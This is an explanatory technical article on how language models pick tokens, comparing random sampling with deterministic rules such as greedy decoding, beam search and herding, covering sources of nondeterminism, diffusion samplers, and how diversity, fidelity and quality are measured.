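# Deterministic alternatives to random token sampling in language models: effects on diversity, fidelity and quality

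## How does a language model choose its next token, and where does the randomness enter?

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and calculates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. A separate procedure, called the decoding rule, then picks one. Most chatbots and coding assistants use a rule that picks at random, giving likelier words a better chance, so the same question can get different answers.

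Deterministic methods start from the same probabilities as a random sampler but choose without randomness. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several promising drafts at once and returns the one with the highest score. Herding tracks how often each option should have come up by now and picks the one furthest behind. Other methods list distinct answers instead of drawing them at random.

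### From text to probabilities

Models work on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A vocabulary usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For each token in the vocabulary the network outputs one number, a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits are log-probabilities up to a shared constant (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). Because an exponential is never zero, every token keeps some probability, even one that makes no sense in context.

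Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking a question and refusing the request. The tokens' logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

Once the decoding rule has picked a token, the system appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities along the way, which is the chain rule:

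P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The number of possible outputs grows very fast with length. Hydari and Iqbal count about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token continuations for a model with 50,000 tokens to choose from. A toy model with two tokens, A and B, and two-token outputs is small enough to write out in full. Its first token is A with probability 0.6. Its second token is A with probability 0.55 if the first was A and 0.9 if the first was B.

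| Output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.6 × 0.55 | 0.33 |
| AB | 0.6 × 0.45 | 0.27 |
| BA | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| BB | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding picks A, then A again, but the mode, the most probable complete output, is BA. Greedy decoding misses it because it chooses the first token using only that token's probability, which is highest for A, and the advantage of starting with B appears one step later.

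### Reshaping the distribution

The plainest random rule is ancestral sampling, which draws each token from the model's unmodified distribution given the tokens before it:

xₜ ~ P(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Over many runs on the toy model, pure sampling produces the four outputs in 33, 27, 36 and 4% of runs, which exactly follows the model's probabilities for whole sequences. Few people use pure sampling in practice. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) attributes its poor text to the unreliable tail of the distribution, the many tokens that each have a tiny probability. If bad tokens hold 1% of the probability at each step, an answer of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and everything after it has to continue from the mistake.

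Most systems transform the probability distribution before they draw a token from it. Aboulalaâ treats the transformation and the draw as separate operations, and complains that most explanations leave out the draw. The familiar settings (temperature, top-k, top-p, min-p) are all part of the transformation.

Temperature divides the logits by a number T before the softmax:

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

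A temperature (T) below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. In the customer-support case, the leading token has a probability of 0.637 at T = 1, 0.869 at T = 0.5 and 0.453 at T = 2. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually uses greedy decoding instead.

Temperature is applied one token at a time, so lowering it can make the model's most probable complete output less likely. In the toy model, setting T = 0.5 lowers the probability of BA, the mode, from 0.36 to 0.304 and raises that of AA from 0.33 to 0.415, making AA the most common output. Applying the same sharpening to the four complete outputs (squaring each probability, then rescaling) would instead raise BA to 0.414. Lowering the temperature at each step moves the sampler towards the greedy output, which may not be the model's most probable output.

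Truncation deletes the tail outright. Top-k sampling keeps the set K of the k most probable tokens and rescales them to sum to 1:

p̃ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ∈K pⱼ for tokens in K, and 0 for all others

Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, rescales in the same way but lets the size of K vary. It adds tokens from the most probable downwards and stops as soon as

Σⱼ∈K pⱼ ≥ p

Min-p sampling sets a bar relative to the leading token, with m a number between 0 and 1:

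K = { i : pᵢ ≥ m × maxⱼ pⱼ }

For the support agent, top-k with k = 2 keeps two tokens. Top-p at 0.9 keeps three, as does min-p at m = 0.1, which sets the probability threshold at 0.064. Ahmed and Singh explain that top-p was introduced because a fixed k ignores how confident the model is in a given context. Top-p accounts for that confidence but can still admit unlikely tokens at high temperatures, which min-p aims to prevent.

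Truncation reduces fidelity to the model's distribution. Applying min-p with m = 0.2 to the toy model leaves the first step unchanged, but after B the threshold is 0.18, which excludes a second B (probability 0.1). BB can no longer occur, and the probability of BA rises from 0.36 to 0.40. That may well be desirable if BB is gibberish.

### Two ways to make the draw

Except at extreme settings such as k = 1, these transformations leave more than one possible token. The computer chooses among them using a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output behaves like a stream of random numbers.

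Inverse-CDF sampling uses one random number to choose each token. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into consecutive segments, one for each token in the vocabulary, with each segment as long as its token's probability. It then draws u uniformly from the interval and selects the token whose segment contains u, which is the first i for which p₁ + … + pᵢ > u. In the toy model's first step, A occupies 0 to 0.6 and B occupies the rest, so u = 0.7 selects B.

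Gumbel-max sampling needs one random number for every token in the vocabulary. For each token i it draws uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, turns it into noise with gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and selects

argmaxᵢ (log pᵢ + gᵢ)

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). It isn't obvious that taking a maximum should give a faithful sample, but the proof is short. Suppose token i ends up with the score s. Another token j stays below s with probability exp(−pⱼe⁻ˢ). The noise terms are independent and the other tokens' probabilities sum to 1 − pᵢ, so all of them stay below s with probability exp(−(1 − pᵢ)e⁻ˢ). Token i's own score has density pᵢe⁻ˢ exp(−pᵢe⁻ˢ) at s. Multiply the two and the exponents combine:

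pᵢ × e⁻ˢ exp(−e⁻ˢ)

Everything after pᵢ is the density of a standard Gumbel variable, which integrates to 1 over all values of s, so token i is chosen with probability exactly pᵢ. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) proves the same for unnormalised scores, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which is largest. Software can therefore add the noise directly to the logits and skip the softmax. *FlashSampling* (2026) uses this shortcut to build a fast exact sampler.

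In one complete draw from the toy model, the first step has log-probabilities of −0.511 for A and −0.916 for B. Uniform numbers of 0.30 for A and 0.70 for B give noise of −0.186 and 1.031. The scores are then −0.696 and 0.115, so B is chosen even though it is the less likely token. After B, the log-probabilities are −0.105 for A and −2.303 for B. Uniform numbers of 0.50 and 0.80 give noise of 0.367 and 1.500, so the scores are 0.261 and −0.803. A is chosen, and the output is BA.

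*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern inference engines (the programs that run models for users), including the widely used vLLM, sample this way because it suits graphics processors better than the inverse-CDF method. In its version, the temperature multiplies the noise, so the rule selects the largest zᵢ + T × gᵢ, and setting T to zero gives greedy decoding. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) also uses the noise to draw several different outputs at once, by taking the k largest scores.

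### What happens when the probabilities shift

Both methods sample exactly from the model's probabilities, so their long-run token frequencies are the same. But they respond differently when the random numbers stay fixed and the probabilities change slightly.

Suppose a small change shifts the probabilities of three tokens from 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44. Under inverse-CDF sampling, the first boundary on the line moves from 0.10 to 0.12 and the second from 0.55 to 0.56. A draw that lands in either gap now selects a different token, which happens 3% of the time. Draws in the second gap switch from the third token to the second, which is unnecessary because the odds between those two haven't changed. Gumbel-max sampling avoids this switch. The first token's score has risen relative to the other two, so the only possible change is a switch to the first token, which happens 2%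 of the time.

Fanucci and El Hassani (2026), in *Gumbel Substitution*, measured this on a model with 9 billion parameters. In the network they run, independent operators generate training text with noise that a coordinator fixes in advance. A trainer then recomputes which token its own copy of the model would have picked with the same noise. The copies differ slightly, for instance in numerical precision. The table shows how often the two sides picked different tokens, counting only positions where the most likely token had a probability below 0.99. Total variation is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one side's distribution into the other's.

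| Condition | Total variation | Tokens changed, inverse-CDF | Tokens changed, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit output layer | 0.0122 | 3.73% | 1.55% |
| 32-bit output layer | 0.0044 | 2.18% | 0.85% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.0318 | 8.06% | 3.88% |

Gumbel-max changed its token 2.1 to 2.6 times less often than inverse-CDF sampling. No method of sharing random numbers can push the rate below the total variation d, and the rate for Gumbel-max is in theory at most 2d/(1 + d), so its measured rates could not have been much lower. The inverse-CDF sampler in this test laid out the tokens in vocabulary order, where tiny changes in the probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens add up and shift the boundaries of the likely ones. A different order might do better. The difference mattered in practice, because with inverse-CDF sampling an earlier version of the network's honesty check rejected 55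 of 64 honest groups of instruction-following answers.

### Four meanings of "deterministic"

People call a decoding method deterministic for at least four reasons, and they don't always go together.

Some rules make no random draws. The simplest is greedy decoding, which returns AA every time on the toy model and never produces the other three outputs, although they hold 67% of the probability. Herding is also deterministic, but its choices can vary from one round to the next because each choice updates a running record of how far each option has fallen behind its share of the probability.

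Other rules draw one random number at the start and compute the rest. For the toy model, one number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is enough to sample exactly. A number below 0.33 gives AA, one from 0.33 to 0.60 gives AB, one from 0.60 to 0.96 gives BA, and anything higher gives BB. A draw of 0.7 therefore gives BA, and the second token needs no further draw. Over many runs, each with a new starting number, the four outputs appear in the proportions the model assigns them.

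A third use of the word refers to a fixed seed. The seed sets the starting state of the pseudorandom generator, so the same seed produces the same stream of "random" numbers. Hydari and Iqbal formally describe the output as a function of its inputs once the generator's starting state, the weights, the context and the numerical environment are fixed.

Fixing the seed makes a sampler repeatable without making it greedy. The seed used in the worked draw above returns BA on every rerun, whereas greedy decoding never returns BA. Other seeds return AB or, occasionally, BB, and across all seeds the four sequences again have shares of 33, 27, 36 and 4%. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, sharpens the distribution but leaves each run random.

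*CertMark* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) hides a message in generated text by letting the message and a secret key determine the Gumbel noise. The sampler uses no fresh randomness, so the same prompt with the same message and key produces the same text. Averaged over keys, however, every possible text has exactly the probability that ordinary sampling would give it, assuming that the keyed function behaves like a truly random one. Outputs made with one key aren't necessarily independent of each other, so this fidelity on average doesn't guarantee much variety to someone who holds a single key.

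Lastly, "deterministic" can mean that the same prompt always produces bit-identical output. This depends on the hardware and software as much as on the decoding rule, and greedy decoding often doesn't achieve it.

### Why temperature 0 can still vary

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a long sum affects its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. Computing a network's logits takes an enormous number of additions.

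A user's logits depend very slightly on how busy the server is. The server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and its low-level routines decide how to split up a sum according to how many requests there are. The lab found that this explains the variation, rather than the popular explanation that a graphics processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and so add things up differently each time. When one matrix multiplication is repeated a thousand times on identical data, the results are identical in every bit.

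The effect on text can be large. The lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the lab replaced the routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

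Rounding errors this small can only change a greedy choice when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's top choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. In one run at 16-bit precision (float16), 62 of 32,640 choices flipped, and in every case the two highest logits were within 0.05 of each other. Flips were much more common at lower precision. A second set of runs produced 320 flips with bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format that is common in practice, 45 with float16 and none with 32-bit numbers.

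Even a flip rate of 1% or less can change many responses, because a single flip changes the text that follows it. On grade-school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the responses in their baseline differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the software routine that computes attention (the step in which the network combines information from earlier tokens), and the text changed on 39 to 55% of prompts. Different text often still contains the same final answer, so these figures overstate the effect on accuracy. Even so, a single greedy run isn't a fixed reference point, though many comparisons use it as one.

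Exact repeatability slows generation. In the lab's test, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary routines and 42 with an improved version of the consistent ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its implementation in the SGLang inference engine and recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. SGLang also accepts a seed with each request and uses a hash function to compute the Gumbel noise from it, so a request at a temperature above 0 gets the same noise whatever else is in the batch.

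Using the same random seed doesn't guarantee the same text. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when two parties ran a model separately with a shared seed, but a long answer can still diverge at many points. Fanucci and El Hassani regenerated 128 texts on the same graphics card with the same noise, using ordinary routines, and only 67 matched the originals exactly.

### Models that revise the whole text

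Unlike models that generate text from left to right, a discrete diffusion model starts from fully corrupted text and repairs it over many steps. Training corrupts each position of a clean text independently, keeping the token with probability α and replacing it with probability 1 − α. Masked corruption replaces the token with a special mask token. Uniform corruption replaces it with a token drawn at random from the entire vocabulary, so nothing marks which positions are wrong. As α falls from 1 to 0, the text turns into a row of masks or random tokens, and the network learns to predict the original from every stage in between.

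Generation reverses this process. A masked model starts with all masks, fills in some at each step and, in the standard version, doesn't change them afterwards; a uniform model starts with random tokens and can change any position repeatedly. Randomness can enter through the starting text (in the uniform case), the choice of positions to update, and the draw of each new token, for which Gumbel-max works as it does in a left-to-right model. Updating several positions at once can give combinations of tokens the wrong probability, because the model draws each token independently. Suppose a masked model has learned the toy distribution perfectly and fills both positions in one step. It correctly gives A a probability of 0.6 in the first position and 0.69 in the second, but the independent draws produce BB with probability 0.4 × 0.31 = 0.124, about three times the correct value of 0.04. Filling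 one position and then running the network again to fill the other gives the correct probability, but takes two passes instead of one.

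## How are quality, diversity and fidelity to the model's probabilities measured?

### Three kinds of fidelity

A decoding rule can follow a model's probabilities in three senses. It has step fidelity if, given the text so far, it chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it, as inverse-CDF and Gumbel-max sampling do. It has average fidelity if, over many choices, each token's share matches the average of the probabilities the model gave it. It has sequence fidelity if, over many runs, each complete output appears as often as the model's probability for it implies.

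In a left-to-right model, step fidelity at every step gives sequence fidelity because, by the chain rule, a sequence's probability is the product of its step probabilities. This no longer holds when a diffusion model fills several positions at once. In the earlier toy example, each position had the right probabilities, yet BB came up three times too often.

Average fidelity is a much weaker guarantee, because a rule can match the model's token probabilities on average and still produce whole outputs at the wrong rates. Suppose a model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each at every step, whatever came before, and writes outputs of four tokens. Each of the 16 possible outputs then has a probability of 1/16. A rule that picks its first token at random and alternates from there produces ABAB and BABA half the time each. Exactly half of the tokens in every output are A, so the rule's average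 fidelity is perfect, whereas random sampling achieves that balance in only 37.5% of outputs. But ABAB and BABA are each eight times too common, and the other 14 outputs never appear.

Herding alternates in this way on such a model. In *Deterministic Discrete Denoising*, Suzuki, Kurebayashi and Yamashita (2026) proved average fidelity for their herding sampler. Over T steps, the gap between frequencies and average probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for random draws. The theorem doesn't establish sequence fidelity.

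### Diversity within a text and across texts

Papers often report a single figure for "diversity" or "entropy", which can mean diversity within each text or across texts. A program that returns the same sonnet to every request has plenty of diversity within the text but none across texts. One that answers "cat cat cat" to one request and "dog dog dog" to the next varies across texts but repeats the same word within each.

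Entropy across outputs measures how evenly a decoding rule spreads its probability over complete texts:

H = −Σₓ P(x) log P(x)

For the toy model with outputs AA, AB, BA and BB, ancestral sampling has an entropy of 1.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is as varied as an even choice among e^1.22 ≈ 3.4 outputs. Greedy decoding has an entropy of 0. Real models have too many outputs to sum over, but we can estimate the entropy by averaging −log P(x) over random samples if we can calculate each output's probability under the decoding rule. Entropy does not depend on meaning, so gibberish raises it and two paraphrases count as different outputs.

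Papers on diffusion models usually report unigram entropy, which looks inside one text. If f(w) is the share of the text's tokens that are w, it equals

−Σ f(w) log f(w)

*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) reports a mean unigram entropy of 5.43 for held-out human text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The middle half of the texts fell between 5.37 and 5.55. Shuffling a text's words leaves its unigram entropy unchanged. The measure also misses repetition across texts, so a program that always produced the same sonnet would score as well as one that wrote a new sonnet each time.

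A cruder measure, distinct n-grams, divides the number of different runs of n tokens by the total number of runs. Researchers can apply it to one text or to many pooled texts. Longer texts tend to score lower because they reuse common phrases, so some versions correct for length. *DiffSampling* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) used a corrected version on answers to mathematics problems. Greedy decoding scored 1.67 and solved 95% of the problems. Top-p sampling at a temperature of 2 scored 8.30 but solved only 30%, so most of the extra diversity was useless.

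They also compared the answers' meanings. A second network turned each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding), and they measured how far apart the embeddings were. Greedy decoding scored 0.72, the same as most of the random methods. But the test compared answers to different questions, which differ under any decoding rule. Measuring how much diversity randomness adds requires several answers to the same question.

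### Measuring a set of answers

Coverage is the total model probability of the distinct outputs in a set. In the toy model, listing BA and AA gives a coverage of 0.69. Two random samples cover only 0.52 on average, because they are sometimes identical.

Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, calculate coverage after truncation. With the min-p setting from the earlier example, AA, AB and BA therefore have a coverage of 1, although they hold 0.96 of the original probability. This makes coverage comparable only under the same truncation. Coverage also doesn't measure correctness, though in the same paper, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose with coverage.

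Two other metrics measure whether answers are correct. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k outputs is correct. Maj@k is the share for which the most common final answer among k outputs is correct, so it measures the accuracy of self-consistency.

Pass@k and maj@k can move in opposite directions as k grows. If a model gives the correct answer to a problem 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time, the chance that eight samples include a correct answer is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, and it approaches 100% with more samples. The chance that the correct answer wins the vote approaches zero, because the wrong answer is more common. A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct output, for instance by running tests on a program. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses, so blind guessing on four-option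 questions scores 90% at k = 8.

Rankings by pass@k can depend on k. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) tested a sampler designed to explore more widely. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the sampler had a lower pass@8 but a higher pass@32 and pass@64.

### Why dull text gets good scores

Human ratings are the most direct measure of writing quality, but they are expensive. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, needed more than 38,000 ratings to compare a handful of decoding rules. Most papers on diffusion models use generative perplexity instead. A second language model, usually GPT-2 Large from 2019, calculates the probability of each token in the generated text:

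GenPPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p_ref(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If the second model gives every token a probability of 1/50, the score is 50. Lower scores count as better, although repetitive text can score lower than human writing. A text that repeats one phrase until the second model gives each next token a probability of 0.9 scores 1.11, while human-written web text scores about 17.5 under a left-to-right model trained on similar text.

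Pynadath and colleagues explain the problem with an identity. Measured per token,

log GenPPL = KL + H

Here H is the entropy of the generated text, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator's distribution is from the second model's. If H falls by 0.3 and KL stays the same, generative perplexity falls by 26%, although the generator is no closer to its target.

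Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of this in *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?*, using a simple generator that chooses each token based on the one before it, with known probabilities. Text sampled exactly from those probabilities had a generative perplexity of 688.4. Raising the probabilities to the 25th power and rescaling them, equivalent to a temperature of 0.04, lowered the perplexity to 1.27 but destroyed the text's variety.

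A stronger grading model only partly fixes misleading scores on repetitive text. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports that GPT-2 Large gives such text "suspiciously low values". It recommends Gemma 2 9B, a newer and larger model, as a better stand-in for human language, but reports that Gemma has some of the same weakness. *Block Diffusion* (2025) replaces degenerate low-entropy samples with newly generated ones before calculating the score.

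MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of reference texts, usually human ones. It turns each text into an embedding, groups similar embeddings into clusters and compares the two collections' distributions over the clusters, P and Q. For mixtures R = αP + (1 − α)Q, with α running from 0 to 1, it plots KL(P‖R) against KL(Q‖R). The score is an area computed from this curve, and a higher score means the collections are more similar. Because MAUVE compares collections, it can detect a lack of variety across texts that generative perplexity misses. But it doesn't detect errors that leave the texts' clusters unchanged. Because it measures similarity to the reference texts, a decoding rule can also raise the score by departing from the model's own probabilities.

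### How 32-bit noise distorted the scores

Masked diffusion models once seemed to write better than left-to-right models, as measured by generative perplexity. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced this apparent lead to rounding in the random noise.

Gumbel noise, −log(−log u), grows as the uniform number u approaches 1. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, which caps the noise at 16.6. With 64-bit numbers the cap is 36.7. An unlikely token is chosen only if its noise value is large, so the lower cap reduces its chances.

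A single draw in a left-to-right model is hardly affected. For example, a token with probability 0.01% is still chosen 99.9% as often as it should be. The error is larger in masked diffusion because the relevant probabilities are much smaller. At each step a masked position can also stay masked, and at the first of 2,048 equal steps it does so with probability 2,047/2,048, so every real token's probability is divided by 2,048. A token with probability π in the draw is chosen about exp(−2⁻²⁴/π) times as often as it should be. This factor is 0.99 for a token to which the network assigns 1% probability, 0.89 at 0.1%, and 0.30 at 0.01%.

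The effect resembles a lower temperature, which nobody had asked for. It also gets worse with more steps, although more steps should make the sampler more accurate. At about 50,000 steps generative perplexity fell below 15, and one sample consisted largely of the word "lane". Zheng and colleagues confirmed the cause by drawing 64-bit noise and deliberately imposing the 32-bit cap on it:

| Noise | Unigram entropy | Generative perplexity |
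|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| 64-bit with the 32-bit cap | 5.12 | 28.64 |
| 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.24 |

Each row averages only eight samples, but the differences are large and the same fault appears in the capped version. In the corrected comparison, masked diffusion models scored around 100, while a left-to-right model with the same architecture and training scored below 40.

Later researchers mostly switched to 64-bit sampling, and *Beyond Masks* (2026) and *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) still use it. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) reports both figures for its models, and for one of them the figure was 76.12 with 32-bit noise and 121.99 with 64-bit noise. The other remedy is a sampler from Zheng and colleagues that chooses which position to unmask before drawing its token, so the draw never includes the option of staying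 masked. *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) notes that this sampler makes 64-bit noise unnecessary but loses the speed of parallel generation because it fills one position at a time.

The fault doesn't affect every 32-bit sampler. *GRAFT* (2026) drew 400,000 tokens with a standard 32-bit routine from a distribution typical of its own model. The unlikely tokens appeared 0.993 ± 0.011 times as often as their probabilities imply, so the test found no distortion.

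### Separating sharpening from derandomisation

The 32-bit fault made random sampling look better by sharpening its distribution, and a deterministic rule can gain in the same way. For example, Suzuki and colleagues' herding sampler roughly halved generative perplexity but also lowered entropy, and they report no comparison with random sampling at a lower temperature.

A fair test must compare the quality of the deterministic rule's outputs with that of random samples that have the same entropy. Researchers can find the temperature that produces such samples by sampling from the same model at several temperatures. If the random samples are equally good, sharpening explains the improvement. If the deterministic outputs are still better, that is evidence that derandomisation contributed to it.

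Zhang and colleagues compared random decoding rules on this principle in 2020. They ran temperature, top-k, top-p and a fourth method on GPT-2 at five settings each, and people rated the 30-token continuations. All the methods did about equally well at high diversity, but top-p did best when quality mattered more than diversity. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same control to compare models rather than decoding rules, raising its own model's temperature until its unigram entropy is comparable to that of the competing diffusion models.

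Matching models' entropy only roughly isn't enough to rank them reliably. Pynadath and colleagues reversed the ranking of three small diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, by changing their temperatures between 0.875 and 1. *CANDI* (2025) found that rankings could still flip when every model's entropy stayed between 5.25 and 5.7. Both papers recommend plotting perplexity against entropy over a range of temperatures. Even then, there may be no overall winner. Duo had the lowest perplexity at the entropy of human text, while CANDI had the highest entropy at the perplexity of human text.

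The result also depends on which entropy is matched. Greedy decoding has zero entropy across repeated runs, which no temperature above 0 can match, so only diversity within texts can be compared. *Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead matched the entropy of the next-token distribution, using a model deliberately overtrained on 2,000 texts, which made it very confident but less repetitive. Sharpening the original model to the same entropy required a temperature of about 0.59. The share of distinct tokens was 0.397 in the sharpened model's text, 0.684 in the overtrained model's and 0.400 in the original model's at a temperature of 1. Overtraining had changed which tokens ranked first, which no temperature can do. But the paper discusses these texts as greedy outputs, and temperature can't change a greedy choice, so the similarity between 0.397 and 0.400 is little evidence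 about sampling.

Temperature is also an imperfect standard for comparing methods that sharpen the model's distribution. Zhang and colleagues proved that, among all distributions with a given entropy, the one closest to the model (in KL divergence) comes from applying a temperature to complete outputs. Applying it token by token generally gives a different distribution, as in the toy model. A deterministic rule could therefore outperform token-by-token temperature sampling at equal entropy because it sharpens better, even if removing random draws contributes nothing. However, being closest to the model doesn't guarantee better writing, and their approximation to whole-output temperature did poorly with human raters.

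### Testing samplers against a known distribution

None of these comparisons can show whether an error comes from the network or from the decoding rule, because nobody knows the true distribution of human text. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by creating an artificial language whose distribution they knew exactly. Using a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, they counted how often each token follows another in OpenWebText and turned those counts into a Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before it.

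For a partly masked text from this language, a standard algorithm can calculate the exact probability of every token at every masked position. It passes information forwards and backwards from the visible tokens. The researchers put this calculation in place of the neural network and ran four existing diffusion samplers on top of it. Any remaining error had to come from the sampler. They generated 512 texts of 1,024 tokens at each setting and measured how far the frequencies of adjacent pairs were from the true ones:

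KL = Σᵢ f(i) Σⱼ f(j | i) log( f(j | i) / P(j | i) )

Here f(i) is how often token i appears in the generated text, f(j | i) is how often j follows it, and P(j | i) is the true probability.

| Sampler | 8 steps | 64 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 1.071 | 0.342 | 0.247 |
| SEDD | 1.081 | 0.345 | 0.245 |
| ReMDM | 1.083 | 0.350 | 0.256 |
| LLaDA | 1.318 | 1.241 | 1.332 |

Exact left-to-right sampling scored 0.245 rather than 0 because half a million tokens are too few to estimate the frequencies of so many possible pairs. Three of the samplers became accurate only as the number of steps approached the number of tokens. With 8 steps, they fill about 128 positions at once, and drawing those tokens independently produces pairs that rarely or never occur in the language. A second test used single characters, which have far fewer possible pairs. In that test, exact sampling scored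 0.003, and MDLM's score fell from 0.110 with 8 steps to 0.003 with 1,024.

LLaDA didn't converge because it keeps the most probable predictions and masks the rest again, which concentrates its output on a few common patterns. As the number of steps rose from 8 to 1,024, its share of distinct three-token runs fell from 0.91 to 0.35. The average negative log-likelihood per token of its text under the true model, which is lower for more probable text, fell from 4.30 to 2.59. Exact sampling scores 4.12, so with 1,024 steps LLaDA scored better than exact sampling on this measure despite its low diversity. The result may not apply to LLaDA with its trained network, whose confidence depends on much more than the previous token.

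MAUVE fell sharply when Tang and colleagues sharpened SEDD's probabilities, while generative perplexity improved. But MAUVE stayed high for ReMDM even with few steps, when the error in adjacent pairs was large. It also barely distinguished two versions of ReMDM whose errors in adjacent pairs clearly differed.

The pair test can still miss failures of sequence fidelity. It would catch the rule that produces ABAB, because A never follows A. But a rule that repeats AABB forever would pass, because all four pairs appear equally often, even though the rule can produce only four different texts at any given length above one token.

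## Why does always taking the most probable token produce repetitive text?

### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding applies one rule at every step:

xₜ = argmaxᵥ P(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Greedy decoding stops when the most probable token is the end token, a special vocabulary entry that marks the end of an output. In the toy model, it returns AA (probability 0.33) instead of the most probable output, BA (0.36), because it can't change its first token after choosing it.

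Beam search postpones the choice by keeping k drafts, where k is the beam width. At each step it extends every draft with every token in the vocabulary, scores each extension by its total log-probability and keeps the k best. Finished drafts keep their scores and stay in the running, and the search stops once a finished draft is in first place. With a width of 1 this is greedy decoding. With a width of 2 it finds BA:

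| Step | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.60, B 0.40 | A, B |
| 2 | BA 0.36, AA 0.33, AB 0.27, BB 0.04 | BA, AA |

A wider beam still doesn't guarantee finding the mode, because the search never returns to a draft it has dropped, even if that draft would have continued well. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds the mode. Adding a token cannot raise a draft's probability, so the search can abandon any draft that is already less probable than the best finished output. In the toy model, once it has found AA at 0.33, it skips AB at 0.27. It still has to try B, because 0.40 is above 0.33, and it finds BA by extending B.

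### The most probable output is not a typical one

The most probable sequence can itself be bad text, so a search that finds it more reliably than greedy decoding does may not improve the output.

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and is thrown 100 times, the most likely single sequence is 100 heads, with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are 17 trillion of them, so the probability of getting exactly ten tails is 13%. About 94% of runs contain between 5 and 15 tails, so the most likely sequence, which has none, is not typical.

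Aboulalaâ uses a coin like this to separate a claim about probability from one about meaning. The first is that a random draw almost never lands on the mode. The second is that text in which every word is the most predictable one carries almost no information, so nobody would want it anyway. Information theorists call the outcomes that do occur the typical set. Their average surprise per step is close to the entropy of the source, which for this coin is 0.325 nats per throw. The all-heads sequence averages only 0.105 nats per throw.

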